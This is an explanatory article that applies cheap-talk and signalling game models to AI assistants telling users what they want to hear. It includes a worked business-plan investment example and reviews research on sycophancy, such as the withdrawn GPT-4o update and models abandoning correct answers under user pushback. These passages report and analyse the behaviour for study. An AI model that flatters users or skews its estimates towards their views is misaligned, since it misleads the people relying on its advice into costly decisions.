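# Signalling and cheap-talk models of what AI systems tell their users

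## What a communication game is and how an AI system fits one

A communication game is a mathematical model of advice. One party, the sender, knows something that another party, the receiver, needs. The receiver reads the sender's message and acts, and both care about the result. Economists developed the main versions between the 1970s and the 2010s, with job applicants, expert advisers and prosecutors in mind. Researchers now apply the same games to AI assistants. An assistant often has information that its user lacks, and its training, or the company behind it, may have pushed its answers towards something other than the user's good, such as a high rating or a sale.

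When a user shows an assistant her business plan and the assistant replies that it looks promising, the assistant is the sender and the user is the receiver. The *state* is whether the plan is sound, which the assistant can judge better than she can. The *message* is the reply, and the *action* is her decision whether to put her savings into the business. Her *type* is what she knows about herself and the assistant does not: how convinced she already is, how well she understands the trade, and whether she wants an assessment or encouragement. *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne's article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a similar real case, involving an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The updated model told users who described a risky business idea that they were right.

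What she should conclude from "promising" depends on which other plans would have drawn the same reply. Suppose three plans in ten are sound, and she will invest only if the probability that hers is sound reaches one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her plan is sound, given praise, is 0.3 times the share of sound plans that draw praise, divided by the share of all plans that do. If the assistant praises every sound plan and no others, praise makes her certain that her plan is sound, and the messages are *separating*. If it praises every plan, her probability stays at 0.3, because sound and unsound plans *pool* on one message. If it praises every sound plan and a share x of the unsound ones, her probability becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

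The modeller cannot choose x freely, because the strategies must form an *equilibrium*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the usual requirements. The sender's message must be the best one for it, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's response must be the best one for her, given her beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule doesn't determine her beliefs after a message that nobody sends, so the modeller has to assume what she would believe if she received one.

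One game can have several equilibria. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example. The world is in state A or B with equal probability, and sender and receiver each earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without messages, each can expect 0.5. With two words, they can each earn 1. In another equilibrium, the sender's words have no connection with the state, the receiver ignores them, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this *babbling*, and it is possible in any cheap-talk game, even when both parties want exactly the same thing.

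### What a message costs, and whether the sender can bind itself

Communication games differ on two points: what a message costs the sender, and whether the sender can bind itself before it sees the case.

In *cheap talk*, messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, and the sender cannot commit in advance to what it will say. Suppose the assistant's maker earns a commission whenever the user invests. If praise led her to invest, the assistant would praise every plan, including unsound ones. Praise would then leave her probability that the plan is sound at 0.3, and she would keep her savings. The only equilibrium is therefore babbling, in which the assistant's messages carry no information about the plan. This case is extreme because the maker wants the investment whether or not the plan is sound. When the two sides' interests partly overlap, an adviser can convey some information,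 but only coarsely, by naming the interval in which the state lies.

In *costly signalling*, sending the message has a cost that depends on the sender's type. Garrido-Merchán restates the condition from Spence's 1973 model: types separate when the difference in cost is large enough that the weaker type would rather not imitate the stronger. For example, an AI company could guarantee to pay users $100 whenever a plan its model praised fails. If one in ten of the plans praised by a reliable model fails, and half of those praised by an unreliable model do, the guarantee costs $10 per praised plan for the first model and $50 for the second. When a reputation for reliability is worth $30 per plan, only the company with the reliable model offers the guarantee, so users can infer which model they face. If the reputation were worth $60, the other company would offer it too, and users could no longer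 tell the models apart. An assistant's ordinary sentences have no such cost, because writing "promising" about a bad plan costs no more than writing it about a good one.

*Persuasion with commitment*, or Bayesian persuasion, keeps messages free but has the sender commit in advance to a rule that the receiver knows. Garrido-Merchán works through the best-known case, in which a prosecutor wants convictions from a judge, and the same arithmetic applies to the business plan. The sender commits to praising every sound plan and exactly three in seven of the unsound ones. Praise then raises the user's belief that the plan is sound to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or one half, which is just enough for her to invest. She invests in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent under full honesty and none under cheap talk. She gains nothing from the sender's messages, because praise only brings her to the point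 where she is indifferent between investing and not investing.

*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) describes these last two games as the benchmarks of the literature, with the sender having no power of commitment in cheap talk and full power in persuasion. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) explains that a sender with commitment no longer has to do what is best for it in each state separately. The sender in the example would rather praise an unsound plan when its rule calls for criticism, and it gains from the rule only because it cannot break it. Well-meaning senders can also have an incentive to break a commitment. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which an informed AI on the defender's side leaves the defender worse off than having no AI. A promise to stay silent would undo the harm if it were believed,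 but nobody has reason to believe it, because the AI has an incentive to disclose the facts once it has seen them.

### Who knows what

The assistant also knows things besides its plan that the user does not. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides whether to hand a task to an AI agent. The agent privately knows whether it is honest, how able it is, and its chance of success at the task. The user knows only the initial odds that the agent is honest and able, and she finds out how well it performs only if she hands the task over. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), the user does not know how reliable the AI is in her own field. A company may advertise its AI's high score in graduate mathematics, but that is very weak evidence of how well the AI will handle her taxes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*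 (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the user does not observe how strongly the AI leans towards her own view, though she knows how that tendency varies across AI systems.

All of this idealises the sender. Arghal and colleagues assume that the agent's internal confidence is accurate. A real model's confidence may not match its ability, in which case the model will mislead people for reasons unrelated to incentives.

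The user has information of her own. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lets both parties observe something that bears on the state, so that a conversation can pool what each knows. The user with the business plan knows her town and her suppliers, and her prompt is a message, just as the reply is. It can also reveal more than she intends. Cheng and Reshidi open with two invented conversations about intermittent fasting. One user writes that the diet has a lot of science behind it, and the other writes that it is mostly a fad. The AI tells each user that she is right and selects evidence to match her view.

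Those two users revealed which kind of user they were, but many users do not. A founder who wants hard criticism before she signs a lease and one who has already signed and wants encouragement may both type "What do you think of my plan?" They pool on one prompt, so the assistant has to choose a single reply for both. Answers can pool too. If the assistant calls both sound and flawed plans "promising, with a few risks to watch", the user cannot tell which kind she has written.

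### Cheap talk or commitment

Researchers disagree about which game an assistant plays. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, choose cheap talk, arguing that a language model gives its advice after seeing the user's case and cannot commit to a policy that an outsider verifies. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, also call advance commitment an unrealistic assumption. Their persuader compensates during the conversation by describing the types it might be, such as honest or dishonest, so that the listener can apply Bayes' rule.

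Collina and colleagues take the opposite view. In their game, each AI designer commits to a conversation rule, which fixes the next reply for every possible beginning of a conversation. Their real-world example of this commitment is fixing a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its replies, and deploying that version. Garrido-Merchán also lists frozen weights as the machine-learning form of a credible commitment. Cheng and Reshidi argue on practical grounds that a company cannot weigh each query as it arrives but can decide at training time how its model turns what it learns into what it says.

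In the theory, commitment requires both that the rule be fixed and that the receiver know it, and this distinction resolves part of the disagreement. Frozen weights fix the rule for as long as the version stays in service, which was not long for the GPT-4o update. They do little to inform users, who cannot inspect the weights to find out how often the model praises unsound plans. Companies do publish statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents one as a public framework, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes a document that the company also uses in training. Users can learn from such documents what the company is aiming for, but how closely a given model follows them has to be tested. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* itself makes an exception for some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit it.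 A user could also learn the rule by watching how praised plans turn out, but few people start enough businesses to learn it this way.

Another difficulty with the argument from frozen weights is that a fixed rule can be exactly the rule a cheap talker would follow. Suppose training rewards each answer according to how a rater reacts to it, and takes those reactions as given. It will then favour the most pleasing answer in each case separately, even when the case is an unsound plan, and freezing the weights doesn't change this. A sender benefits from commitment by taking into account how the receiver's trust would change if the rule were different. Garrido-Merchán makes the corresponding point about learning algorithms: when a party that commits first adjusts its strategy, the adjustment includes an extra term for the other side's response, which is absent when both move at the same time.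 On this view, a company that weighs long-run trust when it trains its models comes fairly close to persuasion with commitment, while a model tuned on one-off ratings is closer to cheap talk, even though its weights are fixed.

The most realistic description of an ordinary user's situation probably lies between the two. The assistant follows some fixed rule, and the user doesn't know which one but has beliefs about the possibilities. Conlon and Schwardmann treat the degree of slant this way, as Arghal and colleagues do honesty.

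### Whose strategy it is

An equilibrium needs someone or something that adjusts the messages towards a goal. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the language model this role by telling it the state and its payoff and asking it for a message. Unless prompted to do otherwise, the models they tested mostly stated the true value plus their own bias, which a strategic sender in that game would not do. If deployed assistants behave the same way, the strategist may be someone or something other than the model.

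Training is one possible source of an agent's ulterior objective. Arghal and colleagues point out that such an objective need not be malicious or even designed, since tuning on human feedback alone can produce manipulative and sycophantic behaviour. No one, including the system, has to intend this. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that early writing on AI safety often treated sycophancy as strategic or deceptive, but that recent work mostly drops that assumption and studies patterns in outputs, because researchers usually cannot observe intent.

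Cheng and Reshidi treat the company as the player and assume it wants its model to look as reliable as its advertising claims. Collina and colleagues do the same, using the example of a medical model sponsored by a drug manufacturer that wants doctors to prescribe its products. They add that the designers might one day be AI systems themselves. The choice of player affects which remedies could work. Competition, reputation and law can change what a strategic company wants, but if the problem comes from the training signal, even a well-intentioned company still has to fix that signal.

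### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary use, "sycophancy" covers both a false estimate and a warm tone. LaMontagne describes how Sinan Aral's group at MIT, with Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, separates the two. *Numerical sycophancy* moves the content of an answer away from the facts and towards the user's beliefs. *Verbal sycophancy* is flattery and reassurance in the wording, whether or not the content is right. An assistant that calls a business plan wonderfully thoughtful and then gives an accurate, dismal sales forecast is only verbally sycophantic.

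Content matters most in a communication game, and Cheng and Reshidi define sycophancy in content exactly. They compare the model's answer with its own best estimate, which equals the user's prior view plus a fraction β of the distance from that view to the model's own evidence. The more precise the evidence, the larger β is. If a user expects 100 customers a day, the model's evidence alone points to 40, and β is one half, the best estimate is 70. A model that answers 70 is honest, even though 70 is closer to the user's view than the evidence alone. An answer of 85 is sycophantic because it is closer to her view than the best estimate is. An answer of 60 is further from her view than the best estimate, which Cheng and Reshidi call exaggeration.

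The calculation gives the user's view some weight because Cheng and Reshidi assume that it reflects real knowledge. If it carries no information, an honest answer should not move towards it. Atwell and colleagues (2025) try to separate legitimate updating from deference with *BASIL*, a method for measuring sycophancy that compares a model's shift with the shift Bayes' rule would warrant. They also find that models shift strongly when the prompt presents a belief as the user's, compared with when it presents the belief as a third party's or includes no belief. Some models generally revise their estimates too little, and for those, sycophancy can make an answer more accurate by moving it closer to the rational one, though for the wrong reason.

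Other papers define sycophancy differently. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on mathematics and medical advice and reported sycophancy in 58 per cent of cases. In about three quarters of these, or 44 per cent of all cases, the model had changed to a *correct* answer. Judged against the model's own best estimate, some of those changes may have been reasonable responses to a good objection. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for advice, defines sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's desired self-image, which can be assessed without a correct answer. Ye and colleagues observe that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in *SycEval* and the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT*.

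Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers to map this variety. They sort behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it responds openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table gives the number of papers on each kind; one paper can count in several cells.

| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: traits and abilities | Person: emotions |
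|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Some 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 89 per cent that training on human preferences is its main cause. The researchers agreed far less on what sycophancy is. Agreement between individual raters was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any two gave matching ratings. The average over all 106 was very stable, at 0.96, so the field as a whole ranks the behaviours consistently even though its members draw the boundary in different places.

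Switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back received the highest rating. Behaviours that favour the user's position scored about the same whether explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). For behaviours directed at the person, explicit ones averaged 1.15, but implicit ones averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while a deferential manner scored 0.21.

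Departure from the model's best estimate belongs in the position half of this table, where the experts recognise sycophancy in either form. This has to include implicit departures. An assistant that mentions only the encouraging facts about a business plan may write nothing false and still leave the user with a higher estimate of the plan's prospects than its own.

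## Theory: why biased senders give vague or empty messages

An assistant whose maker profits from every investment, however bad the plan, cannot convey any information to the user through cheap talk. Most advisers have a milder conflict with the people they advise. A broker, for example, may want a client to invest somewhat more than she should, but not to ruin herself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium such an adviser reveals only a range in which the state lies. The ranges become coarser as the adviser's interests diverge from the receiver's, until a single range covers every state and the message is empty.

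### Why exact figures are not credible

Suppose the user is deciding what share of her savings to put into her business. The assistant knows the best share for her, s, but she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she invests a share a, her loss is (a − s)², so doubling a mistake quadruples her loss. The assistant's loss is (a − s − b)², which is smallest when she invests b more than is best for her. She knows the bias b. If b is 0.12 and the best share is 0.30, the assistant's loss is smallest when she invests 0.42.

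If she took every figure at face value, the assistant would do better to report 0.42 in that case than to report honestly. She could subtract 0.12 from every report, but then a report of 0.42 would lead her to invest 0.30, and the assistant would do better to report 0.54. Whatever fixed amount she subtracts, the assistant gains by adding another 0.12, so exact figures cannot be part of an equilibrium.

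This argument requires the possible states to be close together. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action is 1/16 away from the one it wants, while honesty would lead to an action 3/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, claiming the next state up would move the action further from the one the sender wants than honesty would, so full honesty is an equilibrium. With the same bias, full honesty stops being an equilibrium once the states are close enough together.

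### How wide the ranges are

Suppose two messages lead the user to invest different amounts, a₁ and the larger a₂. The assistant prefers whichever amount is closer to s + b. At one value of s, call it t, s + b is halfway between the two amounts. The assistant sends the message that leads to a₁ when s is below t and the one that leads to a₂ when s is above t, so each message covers a single interval of states.

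The assistant sends the lower message only in states below t, so a₁ is at most t. Since t + b is halfway between the two investments, a₂ must be at least 2b larger than a₁. Only a limited number of investments that far apart fit between 0 and 1, so the assistant has only a limited number of messages that differ in effect.

The user's best response to an interval is to invest its midpoint. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from t₀ to t₁ and the other from t₁ to t₂. A sender exactly at the boundary t₁ must be indifferent between the two messages, so the amount it wants lies halfway between the midpoints:

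t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂) / 4

Rearranging gives t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to 1 when

N × L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The largest possible N is the largest whole number below ½ + ½√(1 + 2/b).

For b = 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.17. Two intervals are possible because 2 × 1 = 2 is below this limit, but three are not because 3 × 2 = 6 is above it. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the upper one has length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The user invests 0.13 after the low message and 0.63 after the high one. If the best share is exactly 0.26, the assistant wants her to invest 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the two messages, as required. If the best share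 is 0.20, the assistant wants 0.32 and prefers the low message. If the best share is 0.30, the assistant wants 0.42 and prefers the high one.

In this equilibrium, bad news is more precise than good news. A discouraging answer means that the best share is in the bottom quarter of the scale. After an encouraging one, it could be anywhere above that, so the right amount might be 30 per cent of her savings or all of them.

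A two-interval equilibrium requires (1 − 4b)/2 to be positive, so none exists once b reaches 0.25. The sender most willing to admit bad news is the one whose user should invest nothing. At b = 0.25, it wants her to invest 0.25. She would invest 0 if it admitted the bad news and 0.50 if it gave the same answer as every other sender. Both amounts are equally far from 0.25, so it gains nothing by admitting the bad news. With a larger bias, it strictly prefers to give the same answer as the others. Only the babbling equilibrium remains, even though both sides still agree that she should invest more in better plans.

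The first four rows of the table come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who use them as a benchmark for language models.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Shortest and longest interval | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 and 0.490 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 and 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

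Even a bias of one per cent of her savings limits the assistant to seven distinct messages.

The vagueness hurts the assistant too. Its expected loss equals the user's plus b², so at b = 0.12 it loses 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium but would lose only 0.014 if the user knew the state exactly. With a constant bias and quadratic losses, an assistant that could bind itself in advance would therefore choose full honesty. In the standard example of persuasion, by contrast, the prosecutor gains from commitment by misleading the judge in some cases.

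Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form under much more general assumptions about preferences and probabilities. Their existence proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* without changing the theorem. The growth of 4b per interval is specific to the uniform and quadratic case.

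### Several equilibria at once

As in any cheap-talk game, babbling is an equilibrium whatever the bias. There is an equilibrium for each number of intervals up to the maximum, so at b = 0.01 there are seven, which differ in how much she learns. In all of them, the meaning of the words is a convention, so "promising" could mark the bottom interval if both sides understood it that way.

Before the state is known, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and Crawford and Sobel suggested concentrating on it. Preferring the same equilibrium does not guarantee that they will play it, however. Wolitzky describes a further argument, made by Chen, Kartik and Sobel in 2008, that rejects an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would reveal itself if it could. At b = 0.12, that sender wants the user to invest 0.12. She would invest 0 if the sender revealed itself,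 and she invests 0.50 under babbling. The sender prefers 0 because it is much closer to 0.12, so babbling fails the test. In the two-interval equilibrium she invests 0.13, which the sender prefers to 0, so the equilibrium passes.

The test is plausible because a sender known to exaggerate upwards should be believable when it admits the worst. Deriving it from more basic assumptions requires that higher states lead to higher messages and higher actions, and also that there is either a small chance that someone is honest or credulous or a small cost of lying. Wolitzky writes that it is unclear whether either of these two requirements would be enough alone. The definition of equilibrium therefore sets only an upper limit on how much an assistant with a given bias can convey in equilibrium, and experiments are needed to find out whether people, language models or learning algorithms end up below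 or above that limit.

### When the sender wants the same reaction in every case

In the examples so far, the assistant wants the user to invest less in a worse plan. An assistant whose maker rewards it for approval may not want this. Suppose the user gives a higher rating the better she believes her plan to be, and the assistant wants the highest rating regardless of the plan's quality. If one message earned a higher rating than another, the assistant would always send that one. All the messages it sends must therefore earn the same rating, which means they all leave her with the same estimate of the plan. She learns nothing about the plan from the assistant's praise.

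Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) showed that this conclusion depends on the sender having only one thing to communicate. In Wolitzky's simple version of one of their examples, a seller has two products and wants the buyer to choose either of them. The buyer's value for each product is uniform between 0 and 1. So is her value of buying nothing, which only she knows. Without any message, she expects a value of 0.5 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller tells her which product is better, she expects 2/3 from that product and buys with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie about the ranking, because naming the worse product would raise the chance of a sale just as much. Both sides gain, though the seller cannot credibly tell her that both products are good.

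A sender that favours one side can still make credible comparisons, but they must change the audience's estimate of the favoured side less than its estimate of the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a news network that profits from making two political scandals look serious, and profits four times as much from the first. Let each scandal's seriousness be uniform between 0 and 1. If the network simply named the more serious scandal, it would always name the first. To remove the incentive to misreport, naming the first scandal must raise viewers' estimate of it only slightly. The network can do this by naming the second scandal whenever its seriousness exceeds about 0.32 plus 0.36 times that of the first, so that the choice depends mostly on the second. Viewers who hear the first scandal named then estimate the seriousness of the two at about 0.56 and 0.26, while those who hear the second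 named estimate 0.44 and 0.74. Four times the first estimate plus the second is 2.5 in both cases, so the network gains nothing by misreporting.

When the state has at least two dimensions, there is always a rule for choosing messages that gives the sender no reason to lie, as long as its preferences are continuous, known and independent of the state. The proof divides the possible states with a line through an interior point, assigns a message to each side, and rotates the line. After half a turn the two messages have swapped sides, so the sender's gain from sending one rather than the other has changed sign and must have been zero at some angle in between. If the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates of each quality, repeating the division within each part conveys almost everything except the one combination of qualities that determines the payoff. An assistant rewarded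 for approval could credibly say that a plan's marketing is stronger than its finances, but not that the plan as a whole is good.

Whether the sender benefits from making comparisons depends on its preferences. A comparison raises one of the user's estimates and lowers another. The seller benefits because it needs only one attractive product. A sender that does better when the user thinks moderately well of everything than when she thinks highly of one aspect and poorly of another would lose by making comparisons, so it would prefer to stay silent. Wolitzky doubts that an equilibrium in which such a sender talks is reasonable.

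### Making good news less convincing

Even with a single unknown, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth can sometimes be informative if the receiver has more than two options. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from no reform, whichever reform is good. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4.

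If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. It becomes credible by making that recommendation less informative. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also in one third of the cases in which reform 1 is good. The probability that reform 2 is good, given the recommendation, is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), or 3/4. At that probability the lawmaker is indifferent and passes it half the time, which gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1. Recommending reform 1 also gives it 1, because the lawmaker can be certain that recommendation is right and always follows it, so the think tank has no reason to depart from its rule.

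Lipnowski and Ravid generalise this. A sender can attain a given payoff above what it gets from silence if and only if some way of informing the receiver would give the sender at least that payoff after every message. In the example, honest advice gives the sender 1 after one message and 2 after the other, so the sender can attain a payoff of 1 but no higher.

The result can also be shown on a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. A sender with commitment can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph, by mixing messages that lead to those two beliefs. A cheap talker can use only horizontal lines, because its messages must all give it the same payoff. In the business-plan example of the previous section, the user starts with a belief of 0.3 that her plan is sound and invests if her belief reaches 0.5. The line from a payoff of 0 at a belief of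 0 to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at her starting belief, which matches the 60 per cent achieved with commitment. No horizontal line above zero reaches her starting belief, because she never invests at beliefs below 0.5. Cheap talk therefore gives the sender a payoff of 0, and the value of commitment is the full 0.6.

Both sides could do better than they do in these equilibria. If the think tank always told the truth and the lawmaker followed its advice, the think tank's expected payoff would be 1.5 rather than 1. Using the payoffs Wolitzky gives the lawmaker, a gain of 1/3 from a good reform and a loss of 1 from a bad one, the lawmaker's expected payoff would be 1/3 rather than 1/9. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that this kind of inefficiency is general when the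 sender's wishes don't depend on the state. For any equilibrium in which the sender's messages change the receiver's action, some other feasible outcome is better for at least one side and worse for neither.

These equilibria may also be fragile. The sender is indifferent between its messages, yet must choose among them based on a state it doesn't care about. Wolitzky points out that a slight private preference for one of the receiver's actions, rather than the state, could then determine the message. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some communication survives certain small departures from the model, for example when the receiver is nearly sure what the sender wants. Indifference could also help an assistant be accurate, because if its training gave even a little weight to accuracy, that weight might break the tie in favour of the truth.

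### What makes messages informative again

Cheap talk is weak because the sender can send any message equally easily in any state. The signals in Spence's model avoid this by costing some types more than others, as the $100 guarantee on praised plans did. A flat charge for praising a plan would not have worked, because every company would pay the same amount for the same benefit. The 2007 survey *Signaling Games* calls the formal requirement the Spence–Mirrlees condition and defines it as an ordering of the slopes of level sets, which means that the types differ consistently in how much cost they will bear for a better reaction from the receiver.

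The size of the cost also matters. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model reassurance between hostile groups. They find that aggressive groups imitate a reassuring message if it costs too little to send, and that peaceful groups don't send it if it costs too much. At costs in between, aggressive groups imitate it just often enough to leave the receiver barely persuaded.

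What a moderately biased sender wants from the receiver, by contrast, already varies with the state, so even a message cost that is the same in every state can lead it to reveal the state. In the investment example, suppose the assistant's maker had to throw away 2b for each unit of the share the assistant recommended. Recommending slightly more than s would then cost the maker as much as it gained, so the assistant would report s exactly. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits Austen-Smith and Banks with the general result that a sender able to burn enough money can reveal everything. The sender may not want to, however. At b = 0.12 the maker would burn 0.12 on average, for a total loss of 0.134, which is worse than the 0.098 it loses under babbling.

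#### Costs of lying

In Kartik's own model, the cost of a false statement rises with its distance from the truth. The cost might come from fines after an audit, from the work of falsifying figures, or from a dislike of lying. In the quadratic version, a sender in state s that claims the state is m bears a cost of k(m − s)². Almost every sender inflates its claim. The receiver knows this and discounts the claim, so the inflation deceives nobody, but a sender that told the truth would look worse than it is. The inflation grows until senders in high states run out of higher claims to make. The receiver can therefore infer low states exactly, but senders in high states all make the highest claim, so the receiver can't tell them apart.

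When the bias b is 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing. If k is also 0.25, solving Kartik's equations gives a cutoff at about 0.275. When the best share is 0.10, the assistant claims 0.48, and the user correctly infers 0.10. Whenever the best share is above 0.275, the assistant claims that she should invest everything, and she invests 0.64. Her expected loss is 0.032, compared with 0.083 under babbling. In general, the assistant conveys some information as long as b is below k + 1/4, and its claims approach the truth as k grows.

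Training that penalises false statements could act as a lying cost for an AI system, and so could a law that fines its maker. The result that nobody is fooled depends on the user knowing both b and k. A user who underestimated the bias would discount too little and invest too much. Credulous users can also limit exaggeration, much as a lying cost does. If some users take every claim literally, an assistant with a moderate bias has a reason not to exaggerate greatly, because those users would then invest more than even the assistant prefers.

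#### Evidence that the user can check

A sender that can withhold evidence but cannot forge it may end up revealing everything. Suppose an assistant's plan is equally likely to score 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the assistant wants the user to believe the score is as high as possible. If the assistant never disclosed the evidence, she would estimate 2.5. An assistant with a 4 would therefore disclose it, which would lower her estimate after silence to 2, the average of the remaining scores. An assistant with a 3 would then disclose too, lowering that estimate to 1.5, and so would one with a 2. Only an assistant with a 1 could stay silent, and the user would infer the score from its silence.

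Cheap talk predicts the opposite of this unravelling for a sender that always wants to seem as good as possible. Kartik connects the two by letting his sender make vague statements at no cost. When lying costs are very low, every sender claims to be the best and the receiver learns nothing, but when they are very high, nearly every sender tells the truth. Vagueness doesn't undo this so long as the receiver assumes the worst state consistent with a vague statement.

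A user of an AI assistant often cannot be so sceptical, because the argument requires her to know that the assistant has the evidence. An assistant that doesn't mention a plan's weak sales record may never have seen that record. Links to sources let her verify what the assistant cites, but they don't help her detect omissions.

#### A sender that knows less

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) give a case in which ignorance makes the sender credible, in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*. A dealer has an artwork that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a poor fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 on either fake. The dealer gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake but loses 5 on a poor fake, because its discovery would damage her reputation.

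If the dealer can tell all three apart, she would use any message that sold originals to sell good fakes too. The buyer would then lose 2 on average, so he never buys. If she knows only whether the piece is fake, she would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so she recommends only originals. He believes her, and each gains 1/3 on average. The paper proves that when the receiver has two actions, any limit on the sender's information that benefits the sender does not hurt the receiver. By the same logic, a company would have more reason to avoid all false answers from its model if it could not predict which ones users would detect.

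### From a fixed bias to sycophancy

The assistant in the investment example advises every user to invest too much. Its messages depend on the state and the bias b, not on the user's opinion of her plan. A sycophantic assistant shifts its recommendation towards that opinion, which can raise or lower it.

Suppose an assistant's best estimate is that a shop will have 70 customers a day, but a fixed upward bias leads it to answer 80. That answer is sycophantic towards an owner who expected 100, but merely exaggerated for one who expected 40. A sycophantic assistant would give the second owner a number below 70, so the direction of its bias has to depend on what the user expects.

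The formula for the number of intervals doesn't carry over without further work to an assistant that leans towards the user's view. Wolitzky's proof that the number is limited assumes that, in every state, the sender wants an action higher than the one the receiver wants by at least some fixed amount. The assistant has no conflict with the user when her view is right, but the conflict grows as the truth moves away from her view in either direction. The assistant also has to know her view before it can lean towards it.

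## Theory: what changes when the AI cannot tell what kind of user it faces

An assistant often cannot tell what view a user holds or what she would approve of. How much its answer reveals then depends on the mix of users who might have typed the same prompt, including what they want and what they already know. Their knowledge matters because it changes how they react to the same answer.

### One answer for two kinds of user

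As an illustration, suppose a business plan is good with probability 0.6, and the assistant knows whether it is. The assistant's reward is the user's approval. We assume that accuracy-seekers approve of an answer unless they find out it was false, and that they find out about false praise with probability 0.25. We also assume that praise-seekers approve of praise and never of criticism. The assistant cannot tell which kind of user it is answering.

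If the plan is good, praise earns full approval from everyone, so the assistant praises it. If the plan is bad, the assistant can expect the following approval.

| Answer to a bad plan | From an accuracy-seeker | From a praise-seeker | On average, with 70 per cent accuracy-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Praise | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |

More generally, let q be the share of accuracy-seekers and d the probability that they find out about false praise. Criticising a bad plan earns q. Praising it earns 1 − q from the praise-seekers and q(1 − d) from the accuracy-seekers, which adds up to 1 − qd. Honesty pays only if q is at least 1 − qd, or

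q ≥ 1 / (1 + d)

When d is 0.25, the cutoff is 0.8. The assistant gains 0.25 from being honest about a bad plan with an accuracy-seeker and loses 1 from being honest with a praise-seeker, so it takes four accuracy-seekers to offset one praise-seeker.

At q = 0.7, a clear majority of users want accuracy, but the assistant still praises every plan. Praise therefore leaves the user's probability that her plan is good at 0.6. If users invest whenever that probability is at least one half, they all invest, including the four in ten with bad plans, whom honest answers would have stopped.

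The share of good plans doesn't affect the cutoff, because the assistant faces the same choice each time it sees a bad plan. Better detection lowers the cutoff, but even if accuracy-seekers always found out about false praise, honesty would be the assistant's best choice only if they made up at least half of all users.

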